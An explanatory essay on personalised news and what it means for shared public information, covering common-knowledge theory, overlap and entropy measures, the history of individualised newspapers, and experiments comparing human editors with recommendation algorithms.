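# Personalised newspapers and AI persuasion: what happens to shared public information when every reader gets a different text

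## What is mass customisation of news, and what does it mean for information to be shared?

Mass customisation means making a different version of a product for each customer at close to the cost of mass production. Stan Davis, a management writer, coined the phrase in his 1987 book *Future Perfect*. He argued that a firm could reach a mass market and still treat each customer individually, as tailors did before clothing factories. Davis (1989), in *From "Future Perfect"*, called it "more than an intriguing oxymoron". Joseph Pine, who had studied the strategy at IBM and MIT, then popularised it among companies. Pine (1993), in *Mass customizing products and services*, described it as producing high variety cheaply, down to goods and services for a single person.

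News is easier to customise than most products. A printed newspaper carried one text because a second version meant new plates and another press run. A website assembles each page when someone opens it, so giving every reader a different page costs little extra. Publishers first used this to choose stories for each reader, and language models can now also write each story differently for each reader. The same models can write a persuasive message for one person at a time, so the record of personalised newspapers may be some guide to AI persuasion. In both cases, the worry is about what the public still has in common when people read different texts.

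### Four arrangements

A local paper could report a town council's vote to close a swimming pool in three ways. With one edition for all, every subscriber finds the same report on the same page. With personalised selection, there is still one report, but the paper's website puts it at the top for a parent who reads about schools and far down the page for someone who reads only the football. With per-reader rewriting, a generative model (an AI system that produces text) writes several versions of the story. The parent's version opens with the swimming lessons that children will lose, and a shopkeeper's opens with the money the council will save. In tailored persuasion, someone uses information about a person to write a message, or have a model write one, that is meant to change that person's view or action. A campaign to save the pool might send the parent such a message to get a signature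 on a petition.

Personalised selection gives each reader a different bundle of standard articles. Two readers can still discuss any article they both read. Rewriting changes the articles themselves for each reader, so two people who have both read "the pool story" may have read different texts.

Tailored persuasion may use the same software as rewriting, but for a different purpose. The newspaper wants the parent to keep reading, while the campaign wants the parent's signature. The distinction is not always clear, since a rewritten story that omits whatever a reader would dislike could change that reader's opinion without anyone intending it.

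### Explicit and implicit personalisation

In *Personalization of News*, Thurman (2018) counts news as personalised only when the outlet itself treats its readers differently in which stories it shows them, when, and how prominently. This does not include the control readers have always had over their news, such as picking one paper over another.

News sites can personalise what readers see in two ways. Explicit personalisation relies on choices the reader states, such as ticking topics for an email newsletter or building a "My Page" from a menu of news feeds. Implicit personalisation infers preferences from data such as the reader's browsing history or location. *The Future of Personalization at News Websites* (Thurman and Schifferes, 2012) surveyed eleven national news sites in Britain and the United States three times between 2007 and 2010. Implicit features grew by 98 per cent over the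 period and explicit ones by 62 per cent. The count is generous because it includes "most read" lists, which can look the same to everybody, and links to related stories, which depend more on the article than on the reader.

Whether the reader or a program selects the news matters for sharing, because readers who chose their own settings know that their page is a private selection, while those whose page was arranged by a program may well think everyone got the same front page. Thurman and Schifferes had a related concern, that readers cannot see this sort of gatekeeping.

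### What "shared" can mean

People who say that the public no longer shares its information may have any of four things in mind:

- People saw the same items. Two neighbours both had the pool story on their screens.
- People hold the same facts. Both neighbours know that the pool closes in June, wherever they learned it.
- People name the same issues. When a pollster asks, both put council cuts among the most important problems of the day. The set of issues that people name in this way is the public agenda.
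- People have common knowledge. Both neighbours know about the closure, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

One of these can easily occur without another. One neighbour may skim the story and remember nothing, so the two have seen the same item but know different facts. If one read the paper and the other heard the radio, they can know the same facts without having seen any item in common. Both may name council cuts as the top issue while one believes that spending rose last year and the other believes that it fell. A whole town may also know about the closure without anyone being sure that others have noticed.

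Personalised selection directly changes which news items people see. Whether it also leaves them with fewer facts in common, or less agreement about which issues are important, depends on what they learn from television, from friends and at work. Evidence that readers see different stories is therefore not enough to show that they know different things.

### Common knowledge and acting together

The game theorist Michael Chwe uses a strict definition of common knowledge in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A fact is common knowledge in a group when every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end.

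In Chwe's example, two colleagues are riding home at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other goes too. If one hears the shout but cannot see whether the other heard it, the safe choice is to stay on. Seeing the other look up is not enough, because the other may not know that anyone saw. If they make eye contact, each knows that the other heard, knows that the other knows this, and so on, so they both get off.

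In *Solidarity in Consumption* (2000), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit put numbers on a problem of this kind. Two people can each stay up to watch the full moon or go to sleep. Sleeping is worth 4 to each of them whatever the other does, while watching is worth 5 in company and 3 alone. Both watching and both sleeping are stable outcomes, since neither person gains by switching alone, but both are better off if they watch together. If one person thinks the other will watch with probability p, watching is worth 5p + 3(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 4 only when p is above one half. Each person's choice therefore depends on what they expect of the other, who is making the same calculation. An announcement that both hear in each other's presence gets them to the better outcome, but one that each hears alone may not.

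Chwe discusses the objection that nobody reasons through endless levels of what people know about what others know. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports an experiment suggesting that people don't need to. Participants chose between a guaranteed profit from working alone and a possibly higher one from working with a partner, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners, or when each had learned the payoffs separately. People seem to distinguish public announcements from private ones and to act on the difference. However, this was a small task with known payoffs, and newspaper readers are in a very different situation.

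Chwe gives a political example from Egypt. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller instead. People could notice the smaller loaves without knowing how many others had noticed, so the change was not a public event in the way that a price rise is.

Newspapers create common knowledge because each reader knows that others are reading the same paper. Following the historian Benedict Anderson, Chwe describes reading the morning paper as a ceremony that people perform alone, while seeing copies of the same paper on the train and at the barber's. This awareness of other readers matters more here than what the paper says. The resulting common knowledge is only rough, since a subscriber could be fairly confident that other subscribers had seen the front page, but much less confident about page 14.

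A public can lose common knowledge even when everyone receives the same message, if each person receives it privately. During the 1996 Republican primary in the United States, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they mirrored the campaign's television adverts. Chwe replies that television viewers know other people are seeing the advert, whereas people who answer the telephone have little idea whether anyone else got the call. Tailoring the messages makes the problem worse, because even voters who know that their neighbours got a message cannot tell what was in it.

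There is a limit to what common knowledge can do. Chwe separates coordination problems, where each person wants to take part if enough others do, from free-rider problems, where each person would rather leave the effort to others in any case. Herders who all know that the common pasture is overgrazed, and know that the others know, still have no reason of their own to hold back. They need rules or penalties. (Even then, getting people to join in enforcing the penalties is usually a coordination problem.)

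### Sunstein's case for shared experience

The best-known argument for keeping a common body of news is in Sunstein's book *Republic.com* (2001), with a shorter version in *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). Sunstein argues that in a diverse society, the system of free expression should expose people to material they would not have chosen in advance and give most citizens a range of common experiences. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, which Sunstein calls general-interest intermediaries, did both. A reader who bought the paper for local news might also stop at a story about Germany. Sunstein feared a package of news that each person designs alone, which Nicholas Negroponte of MIT had named the "Daily Me".

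Sunstein gives three reasons for valuing shared experiences. People enjoy some things more when others are enjoying them too. Shared experiences also give strangers something to talk about, even if they have little else in common. And they help people see one another as fellow citizens, which can lead to practical cooperation. For example, when millions learn of a disaster at the same moment, many of them send money. Sunstein argues that such experiences decline as choices multiply, because fewer people see any given story. When there were only three television networks, the lead story reached many millions of people. This argument concerns the items people see, and doesn't establish whether they end up with fewer facts or issues in common.

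In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from enjoying. People left to themselves tend to pay for too little of it, because much of the benefit goes to others. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit apply similar reasoning to "solidarity goods", such as a presidential debate, which are worth more to each person the more other people enjoy them. Someone who skips the debate to watch a film does not count the small loss to colleagues who would have liked to discuss it the next day. Nor does anyone count the wider gain from living among people who follow public affairs. Individual choices can therefore add up to less shared experience than the same people would want. An announcement is enough for the two moon-watchers, but it would not get the film-watcher to switch, because that person has no private reason to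 do so. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that governments consider subsidies for good programming.

In *#Republic* (2017), Sunstein called information a "public good" because what one person knows can pass freely to others. Sablik (2017), in *Echo Chamber Dot Com*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, doubted that this matters much in practice, because one person's failure to read the news does not stop anyone else from reading it. That seems a fair point about information, but it is weaker when applied to shared experience, where each person who drops out takes something away from those who remain.

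The legal scholar Anupam Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, objected that the experiences mass media offered to everyone were mostly by and for the majority, while minorities got what Chander calls the "Daily Them". If that is right, some of the old common ground existed because newspapers and broadcasters left people out, and losing it is not entirely bad. Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, agreed with much of Sunstein's case but thought the concern exaggerated. Common experience also comes from everyday life outside the media, and Schudson suspected that this kind might even be growing.

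### Two measures

Overlap is the number of items two readers share, divided by the number of items that at least one of them has. Suppose the pool story contains four facts: the closing date (a), the saving (b), the end of swimming lessons (c) and the vote count (d). One reader's version gives {a, b, c} and another's gives {b, c, d}. They share two of the four facts, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The Jaccard distance, which measures how different the two sets are, is one minus the overlap, here also 0.5. For a larger group, one can average the overlap across all pairs of readers.

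The result depends heavily on what one counts. Both readers read the pool story, so their overlap in stories is 1, while their overlap in facts is 0.5. A study that counted only stories would not detect any effect of rewriting stories for each reader. The measure also penalises short texts. A reader with {a} and a reader with {a, b, c, d} have an overlap of only 0.25, although the second reader knows everything the first does.

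For the public agenda the usual measure is entropy, which is higher the more evenly people's attention spreads over different issues. The data come from surveys with questions such as "What do you see as the most important issue facing Britain today?" If a share pᵢ of the answers names issue i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Four issues that people name equally often give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If 70 per cent name one issue and 10 per cent name each of the other three, the first term is about 0.36 and the others about 0.33 each, which makes roughly 1.36 bits.

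Public attention measured as 1.36 bits of entropy is hard to interpret, so Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion*, raise 2 to the power of the entropy and call the result the effective number of issues. The even split gives 4, while the lopsided one gives about 2.6, which means attention is as divided as it would be among 2.6 equally weighted issues. Some older studies instead divided the entropy by its highest possible value for the number of issues on the list. This normalised entropy is 1 for any even split, whether among two issues or eight, so it is no use for comparing agendas of different lengths.

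Entropy for a whole population can also hide who disagrees with whom. If half of a town names crime and half names housing, the entropy is 1 bit, whether each paper's readers are evenly split or all the readers of one paper say crime and all the readers of the other say housing. Calculating entropy separately for each paper's readers distinguishes the two cases, because it gives 1 bit for each paper in the first case and zero in the second.

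Neither measure captures common knowledge. To measure that, researchers have to ask people what they think others believe as well as what they believe themselves. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most whites in their area did.

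## How did newspapers go from one edition for everyone to a different one for each reader?

Newspapers never gave a whole country the same text. Many cities had rival titles, often openly loyal to a party, and a reader of one might never see the other side's version of events. Large papers also printed zoned editions, changing a few pages to give each group of suburbs its own local news and advertisements. Thurman (2011) remarks in *Making 'The Daily Me'* that readers have in effect always personalised their papers by turning to some sections and ignoring others.

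Still, everyone who bought a given edition got the same pages, chosen by its editors. Neil McIntosh, then an editor at the Guardian, told Thurman that the competition between British papers showed how much readers liked ready-made packages that each filtered the news a little differently.

### First! and the "Daily Me"

Publishers tried sending news to homes electronically long before they tried to vary it for different readers. In 1939 a radio station owned by the St. Louis Post-Dispatch began transmitting a daily edition to large facsimile printers in people's houses, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. In the 1980s publishers revived fax editions, this time for offices, and customised a few of them.

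By 1992 a small company called Individual Inc. was selling a fully customised newspaper, First!, to large corporations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Publishing Without Paper or Ink* describes how the company's computers searched a dozen news wires every day, compared each story with each customer's profile, ranked the matches and removed duplicates. The best five or ten stories reached the customer by fax or e-mail by eight the next morning. Five stories a day cost $4,500 a year, or about $3.50 a story, with no advertising to lower the price. The service suited people who followed an industry for a living. A manager who tracked competitors for the computer maker Convex checked it every morning and had cut back on trade magazines.

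The objections to personalised news were already familiar. George Harmon, who taught journalism at Northwestern University, pointed out that readers would not think to list the comedian Pee-wee Herman, or the day's other oddities, in a profile in advance. Stephen Isaacs of Columbia University thought that people who could pick and choose their news would lose what they had in common. Roger Fidler, who was designing a tablet newspaper for the publisher Knight-Ridder, was less worried because he thought most people want news that helps them relate to others. Walter Bender of MIT's Media Laboratory expected that readers would one day have a dial for choosing a conservative, middle-of-the-road or liberal slant. Such a dial would need several versions of each story, which First! did not have.

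In *Being Digital* (1995), Negroponte, a colleague of Bender's at MIT, described how the "Daily Me" would work. Software would read every newspaper and newswire, catch every broadcast, and put together a summary for one person. The summary would mix headline news with "less important" items about acquaintances, people the reader would meet the next day, and places the reader was about to visit. Negroponte thought someone might pay the Boston Globe far more for ten such pages than for a hundred ordinary ones. In *Personalization and the Future of News*, Hindman (2012) traces the idea to the 1970s but says Negroponte's book was influential partly because it appeared just as the web was taking off.

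In this version, software would have selected the news and written a new summary of it, whereas in the version Sunstein feared, readers did the selecting. Newspapers spent the next fifteen years on the more modest goal of letting readers choose among existing stories.

### Printing a different paper for each subscriber

Digital presses print from a computer file without plates, so each copy can be different. In the late 2000s, several publishers tried to sell newspapers made this way, which the trade called "individuated news". The most energetic promoter was Peter Vandevanter, a vice president at MediaNews Group, which owned the Denver Post. "We want to be the iPod of newspapers," he told News & Tech (2008), a trade magazine. The following summer, News & Tech's *Individuated news products take leap forward* (2009) listed five products on the market, including a Swiss paper called PersonalNews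 and *mine*, a magazine from Time Inc.

MediaNews's own product, I-News, moved the printing into the reader's home. Subscribers chose up to 20 of the Associated Press's 240 news categories, plus one city and one public figure. *My Buddy Personalized Newsletter and Me…* (Garber, 2009) describes the result as twelve pages of news on those subjects and two pages of coupons, printed on a special internet-connected printer that the subscriber bought at a discount. The subscriber also paid a modest fee, the newspaper paid for ink and paper, and local businesses paid the newspaper for advertisements. MediaNews planned to match the advertisements to the chosen stories where possible, so a reader who followed high-school sport might see one for a sports shop.

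MediaNews also hoped to save money on printing and delivery. One of its executives, Mark Winkler, said that these were its largest expense, and that 65 to 70 per cent of a newspaper's revenue came from advertisements on Thursdays, Saturdays and Sundays. MediaNews could stop printing and delivering the paper on the other four days if subscribers printed their own copies.

The company tried the idea at a Marriott hotel in Denver in spring 2009. Staff asked arriving guests where they were from and whether they wanted local Denver news. Those who said yes found a paper under the door at six in the morning, with a mix of Denver news and news from home. The software took articles from the late edition of the Denver Post, kept the printed paper's ranking, and added wire stories that matched the reader's preferences. The Colorado Independent's *Print your own newspaper experiment underway in Denver*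 reports that one guest, who had once lived in San Diego and asked for news from there, said the paper was exactly what she had requested. Vandevanter reported that many guests preferred it to USA Today. This is weak evidence of demand, because guests who said no to Denver news never received the paper, and Vandevanter was in charge of the project.

MediaNews next planned to put printers in 25 Denver households and 60 hotel rooms, and then in 300 homes in Los Angeles. MediaPost, which covers the advertising business, relayed doubts that anyone would buy a printer with hardly any other use to pay for news that was free online. MediaNews charged five cents per advertisement per subscriber, so an advertisement in all 300 Los Angeles homes would have earned it only $15. Vandevanter had said that the company trusted its business model but did not know whether readers would want the product. I-News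 seems never to have got past the trial stage. MediaNews may also have had little money for experiments. Gillin (2010) reported that by January 2010 it was restructuring its debts and handing most of its stock to creditors.

In May 2009 the Washington Times printed individual copies of its weekly edition for about 120 paying subscribers, who had said what they wanted more or less of, such as more international news and less sport. The copies ran from 20 to 60 pages, while the standard edition had 40. In *Individuated news can help*, a post on a blog about the new format, Vandevanter (2009) called this a historic first because the Swiss paper had been an unpaid test and Time had given its magazine away. There is no sign that the experiment grew much beyond those 120 people.

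The most ambitious of these papers was niiu, which two founders in their twenties launched in Berlin on 16 November 2009. DW's *The Niiu thing* (2009) presented it as an attempt to resist the growing domination of online news. niiu licensed whole pages from some 20 newspapers, including Bild, Der Tagesspiegel and the New York Times, and added material from hundreds of websites and blogs. Each copy was a personalised selection of pages. Subscribers chose their sources online by 2 pm, and the paper arrived at their door the next morning.

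niiu cost €1.80, or €1.20 for students. Bild cost €0.60 and Der Tagesspiegel €0.95 in Berlin, according to The Local, so a reader could buy both for less than the full price of niiu. The founders relied heavily on advertising as well. In the first days every copy carried a BMW advertisement with the subscriber's own name in it. German law stopped niiu from selling its customer data to advertisers, but it could place different advertisements for men and women, or for different districts, as long as it did the sorting itself. The newspapers that supplied the pages got a fee and statistics about who was reading what.

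Niiu reached more than a thousand apartments in its first week, according to Crikey, and aimed for 5,000 subscribers within six months. It stopped printing in January 2011, about fourteen months after its launch, because too few people had subscribed. Janischewski (2012), in *Relaunch for niiu as iPad app*, reported that the founders planned to bring it back without a print edition.

Mass customisation has to be cheap, but niiu at full price cost three times as much as Bild, and I-News needed a printer in every home. Both also competed with free websites. Surveys had suggested that people would welcome an individualised newspaper, but too few bought one.

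### Readers who would not choose

The web removed the cost of printing, but readers still had to choose their own news. Thurman interviewed twelve senior editors at British and American news sites in 2007 and 2008. Most liked the idea of letting readers personalise their news, but most also doubted that many readers would bother. McIntosh reported "single digit take-up" at the Guardian's site. At the Washington Post's site, Jim Brady estimated that at most a tenth of the people who said they would use such tools actually did. RSS feeds, which deliver new headlines from sources the reader has picked, brought in about 3 per cent of traffic at the BBC and perhaps 8 per cent at the Post. These are editors' estimates, not audited figures, but they all suggest that few readers used these tools.

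Some readers did like customising their news. The BBC let readers rearrange its home page, which was much less work than building one from nothing, and its news editor said this was probably the most popular launch of the previous year. The Wall Street Journal said a significant number of its readers liked its tools. People who follow particular companies or markets for work know what they are looking for, as the customers of First! did.

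Publishers soon acted on the low take-up. Six of the eleven sites that Thurman and Schifferes tracked offered a "My Page" in 2007, but only three did in 2010: the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. Over the same period, the number of personalisation features across the eleven sites still rose from 70 to 118. The implicit features were appealing because they required no effort from readers. They also avoided the problem that people describe their own interests inaccurately and seldom update their profiles when those interests change.

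However, much of what sites added in those years used very little information about the individual reader. In 2009 only the New York Times recommended stories based on a personal profile, which it drew from readers' pages on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. A year later four of the sites showed readers what their Facebook friends had recommended, but there was little to show. Thurman and Schifferes estimated that an average user's 130 friends would together post about one newspaper link a day. One of the two researchers, whose network was larger than average, received four recommendations from the Washington Post's version in six months. In 2010 editors still chose most of what appeared on a typical news page.

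### Why publishers kept at it

The editors Thurman interviewed talked about readers wanting choice and about bringing underused stories to light. They did not mention money, but Thurman thinks it mattered, for two reasons. Software that picks related stories saves on staff, and one supplier, Daylife, promised publishers unlimited content "with little or no staffing". A site can also use what it learns about a reader's tastes in news to help sell advertising aimed at that reader.

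Newspapers badly needed that second source of income. American newspapers' combined print and online advertising revenue fell every year from 2006 to 2010. Advertisers used to pay a premium to appear in quality papers because well-off people read them. Once advertising companies could track those readers across the web, advertisers could reach them more cheaply on other sites, and the companies that held the data took a share of what newspapers still earned. Publishers hoped that personalisation would keep readers on their pages longer and give them data of their own. Many advertisers also paid by the click, so sites could earn more by showing each person something relevant.

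### Hindman's argument that the largest sites gain most

Negroponte expected personalised news to break up the big media companies into "cottage industries". Hindman argues that it does the opposite, starting from how recommendation software works. A common method, collaborative filtering, predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. If the three users most like Maria gave the film *Titanic* one, four and five stars, a simple version predicts that she will give it their average, 3.33. A site with records of more people and more choices can find closer matches.

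Hindman's main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 the film-rental company released about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers and offered $1 million to the first team that could cut the error of its predictions by 10 per cent. More than 5,000 teams took part, and almost three years later an alliance of three won with a system that combined more than 700 models. Yet Netflix said its own site had been predicting about as accurately from the start, because it used more data than the company had released. Hindman concludes that the data mattered more than the algorithm, and that a small site has too few users to collect enough data.

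News is harder to recommend than films, because a story is most interesting when it is new, and at that point hardly anyone has clicked on it. Google News first tried collaborative filtering, which recommends stories that similar readers have clicked on. Readers clicked on its picks 38 per cent more often than on stories chosen for their popularity. Google then added a method that compares the text of a new story with stories the reader has chosen before. This raised clicks by a further 31 per cent, largely by drawing readers away from other parts of the site, but people who saw the combined version also visited 14 per cent more often each day. The infrastructure behind these recommendations probably cost more than $10 billion, by Hindman's estimate, though Google did not build it for news alone.

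Small differences of this kind compound. A site that people visit more often collects more data, which improves its recommendations and brings people back. Readers also have a reason to stay, because a rival with no data about them will at first show them a worse selection. Data gives larger sites a similar advantage in advertising. When Yahoo used records of purchases as well as clicks to choose who saw advertisements, sales in four campaigns rose by 59 to 264 per cent. But purchases are so rare that only the largest campaigns produce enough of them to learn from. A local paper has few such records, and if it publishes six articles a day, its readers do not need help choosing what to read.

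Most of this evidence shows what large sites gained, and Hindman infers from it that small sites lost. One result suggests that a publisher much smaller than Google can benefit too. On the website of the business magazine Forbes, a mixture of the same two methods raised the click rate on recommended stories by 37 per cent compared with a list of the most popular ones. But researchers from Hewlett-Packard ran the experiment, so it does not show that a newspaper could have done the same by itself.

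### Home pages and apps in 2025 and 2026

The large national papers have since built their own systems. In 1996, The Washington Post's home page showed every visitor the same top stories, according to Digital Content Next. The paper's "For You" section now draws on the topics a reader picks when signing up, the reader's history and data on how each story is performing, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*.

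The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. Editors traditionally chose these by hand, but software now helps, as the paper's recommendation team explained in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). According to *Personalization*, a New York Times help page that was online in early 2026, the software uses the stories a person has seen on the site, in the app and in e-mails, any topics the person has chosen to follow, and the person's location, sometimes down to the postcode. When the paper tested a "For You" tab in its app, the tab relied mainly on followed topics, as MediaPost's *'New York Times' Tests Personalization With 'For You' Feature* reported. Readers who would not build their own page may still choose a few topics when an app asks them to.

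Editors keep a good deal of control over personalisation. On the Times's home page, an algorithm fills the "In Case You Missed It" box, but only from stories that editors have selected. Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, follows a similar rule in a weekly e-mail that recommends different articles to each subscriber. In *How NYT Wirecutter shipped a personalized newsletter in 4 weeks*, Chitrapu credits the team's speed to the project's narrow scope and the Times's existing infrastructure. That fits Hindman's argument, since a small publisher would have had to build that infrastructure from scratch.

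Subscriptions have strengthened the commercial motive for personalisation. According to a presentation published by Data Council, the Times's recommendation strategy aims for engagement, with readers visiting more often and making a habit of it. The strategy also aims to recreate the serendipity of the printed paper, which editors in Thurman's interviews had feared personalisation would destroy.

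Taneth Evans, head of digital at the Wall Street Journal, sees personalisation as a great opportunity, but says the paper's readers reject it when asked because they pay the Journal to tell them what is important that day (Owens, *Why don't media outlets personalize their homepages?*). Readers' stated preferences may be no more reliable here than they were in 2007, when many asked for tools that they then ignored. For now, the Journal's editors still curate its home page. The Washington Post, by contrast, began using AI in December 2025 to make a different podcast for each listener, which drew immediate complaints about accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*).

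## Did readers of the same newspaper still read and learn the same things?

Readers of the same newspaper could read and learn different things even when no software chose stories for them. David Tewksbury and Scott Althaus, who study political communication, compared readers of the printed New York Times with readers of its website in two experiments, published in 2000 and 2002.

In the first study, people read one version or the other over several days and then answered questions about the news. Online readers appeared to have read fewer national, international and political stories, and they were less likely to recognise or recall events from those days.

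The less people read of a newspaper, the less their reading has to overlap. If a paper has ten stories, two people who each read seven must have at least four in common, but two people who each read four may have none. In practice they would probably share some, since prominent stories attract most readers. A difference in how much the two groups read is not enough to work out how many stories their readers shared.

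In the second experiment, which lasted five days, some participants read the printed Times, some read it online, and others did neither. Reading the Times changed which political issues people thought were important, and the changes differed between print and online readers.

These experiments compared print with a website and did not test algorithms. A printed page shows how important a story is by its position and the size of its headline, and people come across other stories as they turn the pages. The website gave fewer such cues and left more of the choosing to the reader. Both changed at once, so the results cannot show which mattered more.

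### One personalised slot on a German home page

To test an algorithm, researchers have to change which stories readers see and keep the layout the same. Claussen, Peukert and Sen did this in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021), using a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. The site had more than 20 million monthly visitors, no paywall, and a home page that listed about 80 articles one below the other.

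Each visit to the home page was randomly assigned to one of two versions. In the first, a human editor had ordered all the articles. The second kept the editor's first three stories, but software filled the fourth slot with the article it predicted the reader was most likely to click on, typically moving it up ten places. The other articles kept their order, so the editor's fourth story usually slipped to fifth, and readers could still reach every article. The same person could get the first version in the morning and the second in the afternoon, so the researchers could compare how each reader behaved with both.

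The site's engineers adapted the Google News method that combines a reader's own history with the current interests of everyone else. Leaving out a term for how active the reader is, the score for a news category is

score = p × (N × r + G) / (N + G)

Here p is the share of all readers' recent clicks that go to the category, and N is the number of clicks this reader has made. The ratio r is how often this reader has picked the category relative to readers in general, so r = 3 means three times as often. The constant G is the number of average clicks that each new reader is assumed to have already made.

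Suppose that G is 10, politics attracts 25 per cent of current clicks and football 10 per cent. One reader has an r of 3 for football and 0.8 for politics. On a first visit N is zero, so politics scores 0.25 and football 0.10, and the software offers a story about politics. After ten clicks politics still leads, by 0.225 to 0.20. After 90 clicks football leads by 0.28 to 0.205, and the software puts a football story in the fourth slot.

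### When the editor did better

Across all visits, the software's choices got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared each reader's visits under the two versions, the software's choices got about 4 per cent more clicks. This often-quoted gain applies only to returning readers, because the second comparison leaves out people who came only once, about whom the software had no personal data.

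Even among returning readers, whether the software beat the editor depended on how often they had visited. The editor did better for people with up to three previous visits, and the software did better from around five. By 50 visits, the software's choices were getting 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editor's, and further visits added little. The software also needed recent data. For six days in January 2018, a programming error cut it off from new personal data, and clicks on its choices fell to about 11 per cent below the editor's.

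The editor also did better when the news was surprising. On days when German athletes won Olympic gold medals, the editor's sports stories got more clicks in the fourth slot than the software's did. For political surprises, such as developments in the talks on a coalition government, the software still led, but by less. Across all subjects, the editor beat the software on the fifth of days when readers' demand for some category jumped the most. The university's summary of the study, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), adds that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones.

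### How much narrower did each reader's choices become?

The researchers also asked whether the software narrowed what each person read. They used the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They squared the share of a reader's clicks that went to each news category, added up the squares and multiplied the total by 10,000. Someone who reads only politics scores 10,000. Someone who splits their clicks evenly between four categories scores 2,500, and someone with 80 per cent politics and 20 per cent sport scores (0.64 + 0.04) × 10,000 = 6,800.

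Each reader got two index scores for the fourth slot, one from visits with the editor's choice and one from visits with the software's. The score was 6 per cent higher with the software, a rise of roughly 450 points on an average of about 7,500. For a reader who clicks on only two categories, that is like the favourite's share of clicks rising from 85 to 88 per cent.

One would expect some narrowing from software that looks for each reader's favourite category. The effect was small for people who had visited only a few times and grew as they came back. It was also larger for people whose reading had been narrow before the experiment. Claussen and colleagues describe this as going down a "rabbit hole", which seems too strong for a change of this size in a slot that received about 3 per cent of the site's clicks. Readers clicked on the slot about once in 36 visits, so many of the scores must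 rest on only a few clicks, and anyone with a single click scores 10,000 whatever their tastes.

Categories are also a crude measure of what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news recommender, warns against treating a mix of categories or publishers as a mix of political views. A reader who clicks only on politics may still read stories from every side.

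It is unclear whether the narrowing result survived publication. The experiment's trial registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), lists changes in reading across categories as one of its questions, but it is dated after the experiment ended. The final version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), appeared in Management Science. The abstract is about clicks and does not mention the diversity of reading. Its main new figure is that the best combination of editor and software could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. The published reference list also lacks most of the works the 2021 version cited on political polarisation and filter bubbles, which are personalised selections that screen out whatever does not fit a person's existing tastes or views. The diversity analysis was probably cut, though that would not mean it was wrong.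 The 6 per cent figure is best treated as a working-paper result.

### Narrow reading and shared reading

Even if the result is right, it does not show that readers had less in common. The Herfindahl index describes one reader at a time, while overlap compares two. Suppose a parent and a shopkeeper each read four stories:

| The parent reads | The shopkeeper reads | Herfindahl index for each | Overlap in stories |
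|---|---|---|---|
| Four football stories | The same four | 10,000 | 1 |
| Four football stories | Four business stories | 10,000 | 0 |
| One story each on football, business, politics and culture | The same four | 2,500 | 1 |
| One story each on football, business, politics and culture | Four other stories, one in each of those categories | 2,500 | 0 |

How widely people read doesn't determine how much of their reading overlaps. Two people can both read widely and have no articles in common. If the software had pushed every German reader towards the same big political story, it would have narrowed their reading and increased their overlap.

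Claussen and colleagues did not measure overlap, but their design limited how much the software could change it, because the top three stories were fixed. If two people read the top four stories on the editor's page, their overlap is 1. If the software gives each of them a different fourth story, they share three of the five stories they read between them, and the overlap is 0.6. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because most people do not read all four stories and the fourth slot gets few clicks. The fixed stories also gave everyone some common ground, though nobody had put them there for that purpose.

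Holtz notes in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that some researchers expect recommendations to create filter bubbles, while others expect them to make everyone's choices more alike. The effect may depend on whose data the software uses. In the German experiment by Claussen and colleagues, the narrowing came mainly from each reader's own history. They contrast their result with Lee and Hosanagar's experiment at an online shop, where recommendations relied on what other customers had bought. Individual customers then bought a wider range of products, but sales as a whole became more concentrated.

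Like the public agenda, totals for a whole audience are easy to misread because they don't show how individual readers differ. If clicks are split evenly between football and business, everyone may read both equally, or half the readers may click only on football and the other half only on business.

The total does contain some information about overlap. In a large audience where everyone clicks equally often, the chance that a random click from each of two readers falls in the same category is the Herfindahl index of all clicks combined, divided by 10,000. This chance is one half in both of these cases. It falls if a recommender spreads the audience's clicks over more categories, so what a publisher reports as greater diversity can mean that readers have slightly less in common.

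### Aftenposten's test

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 34-day test, starting at the end of November 2023, on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. Editors placed the first four stories on the mobile front page by hand, along with three or four others further down. Software ranked most of the rest by popularity, recency and how often people who saw them clicked on them. For half of the subscribers, a prediction of the reader's own interest made up 20 per cent of the ranking score.

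The share of displayed articles that people clicked on rose by 14.6 per cent, mostly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. Clicks per person rose by only 1.2 per cent, so personalisation mainly saved people effort.

Holzleitner and colleagues also report that reading became more diverse, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when every section of the paper gets the same number of clicks and approaches 1 when one section gets nearly all of them. The index fell from 0.552 to 0.542. It was calculated for each group of subscribers as a whole, so individuals could have read more widely or specialised in different sections. The drop is tiny, but it also suggests slightly less overlap between readers.

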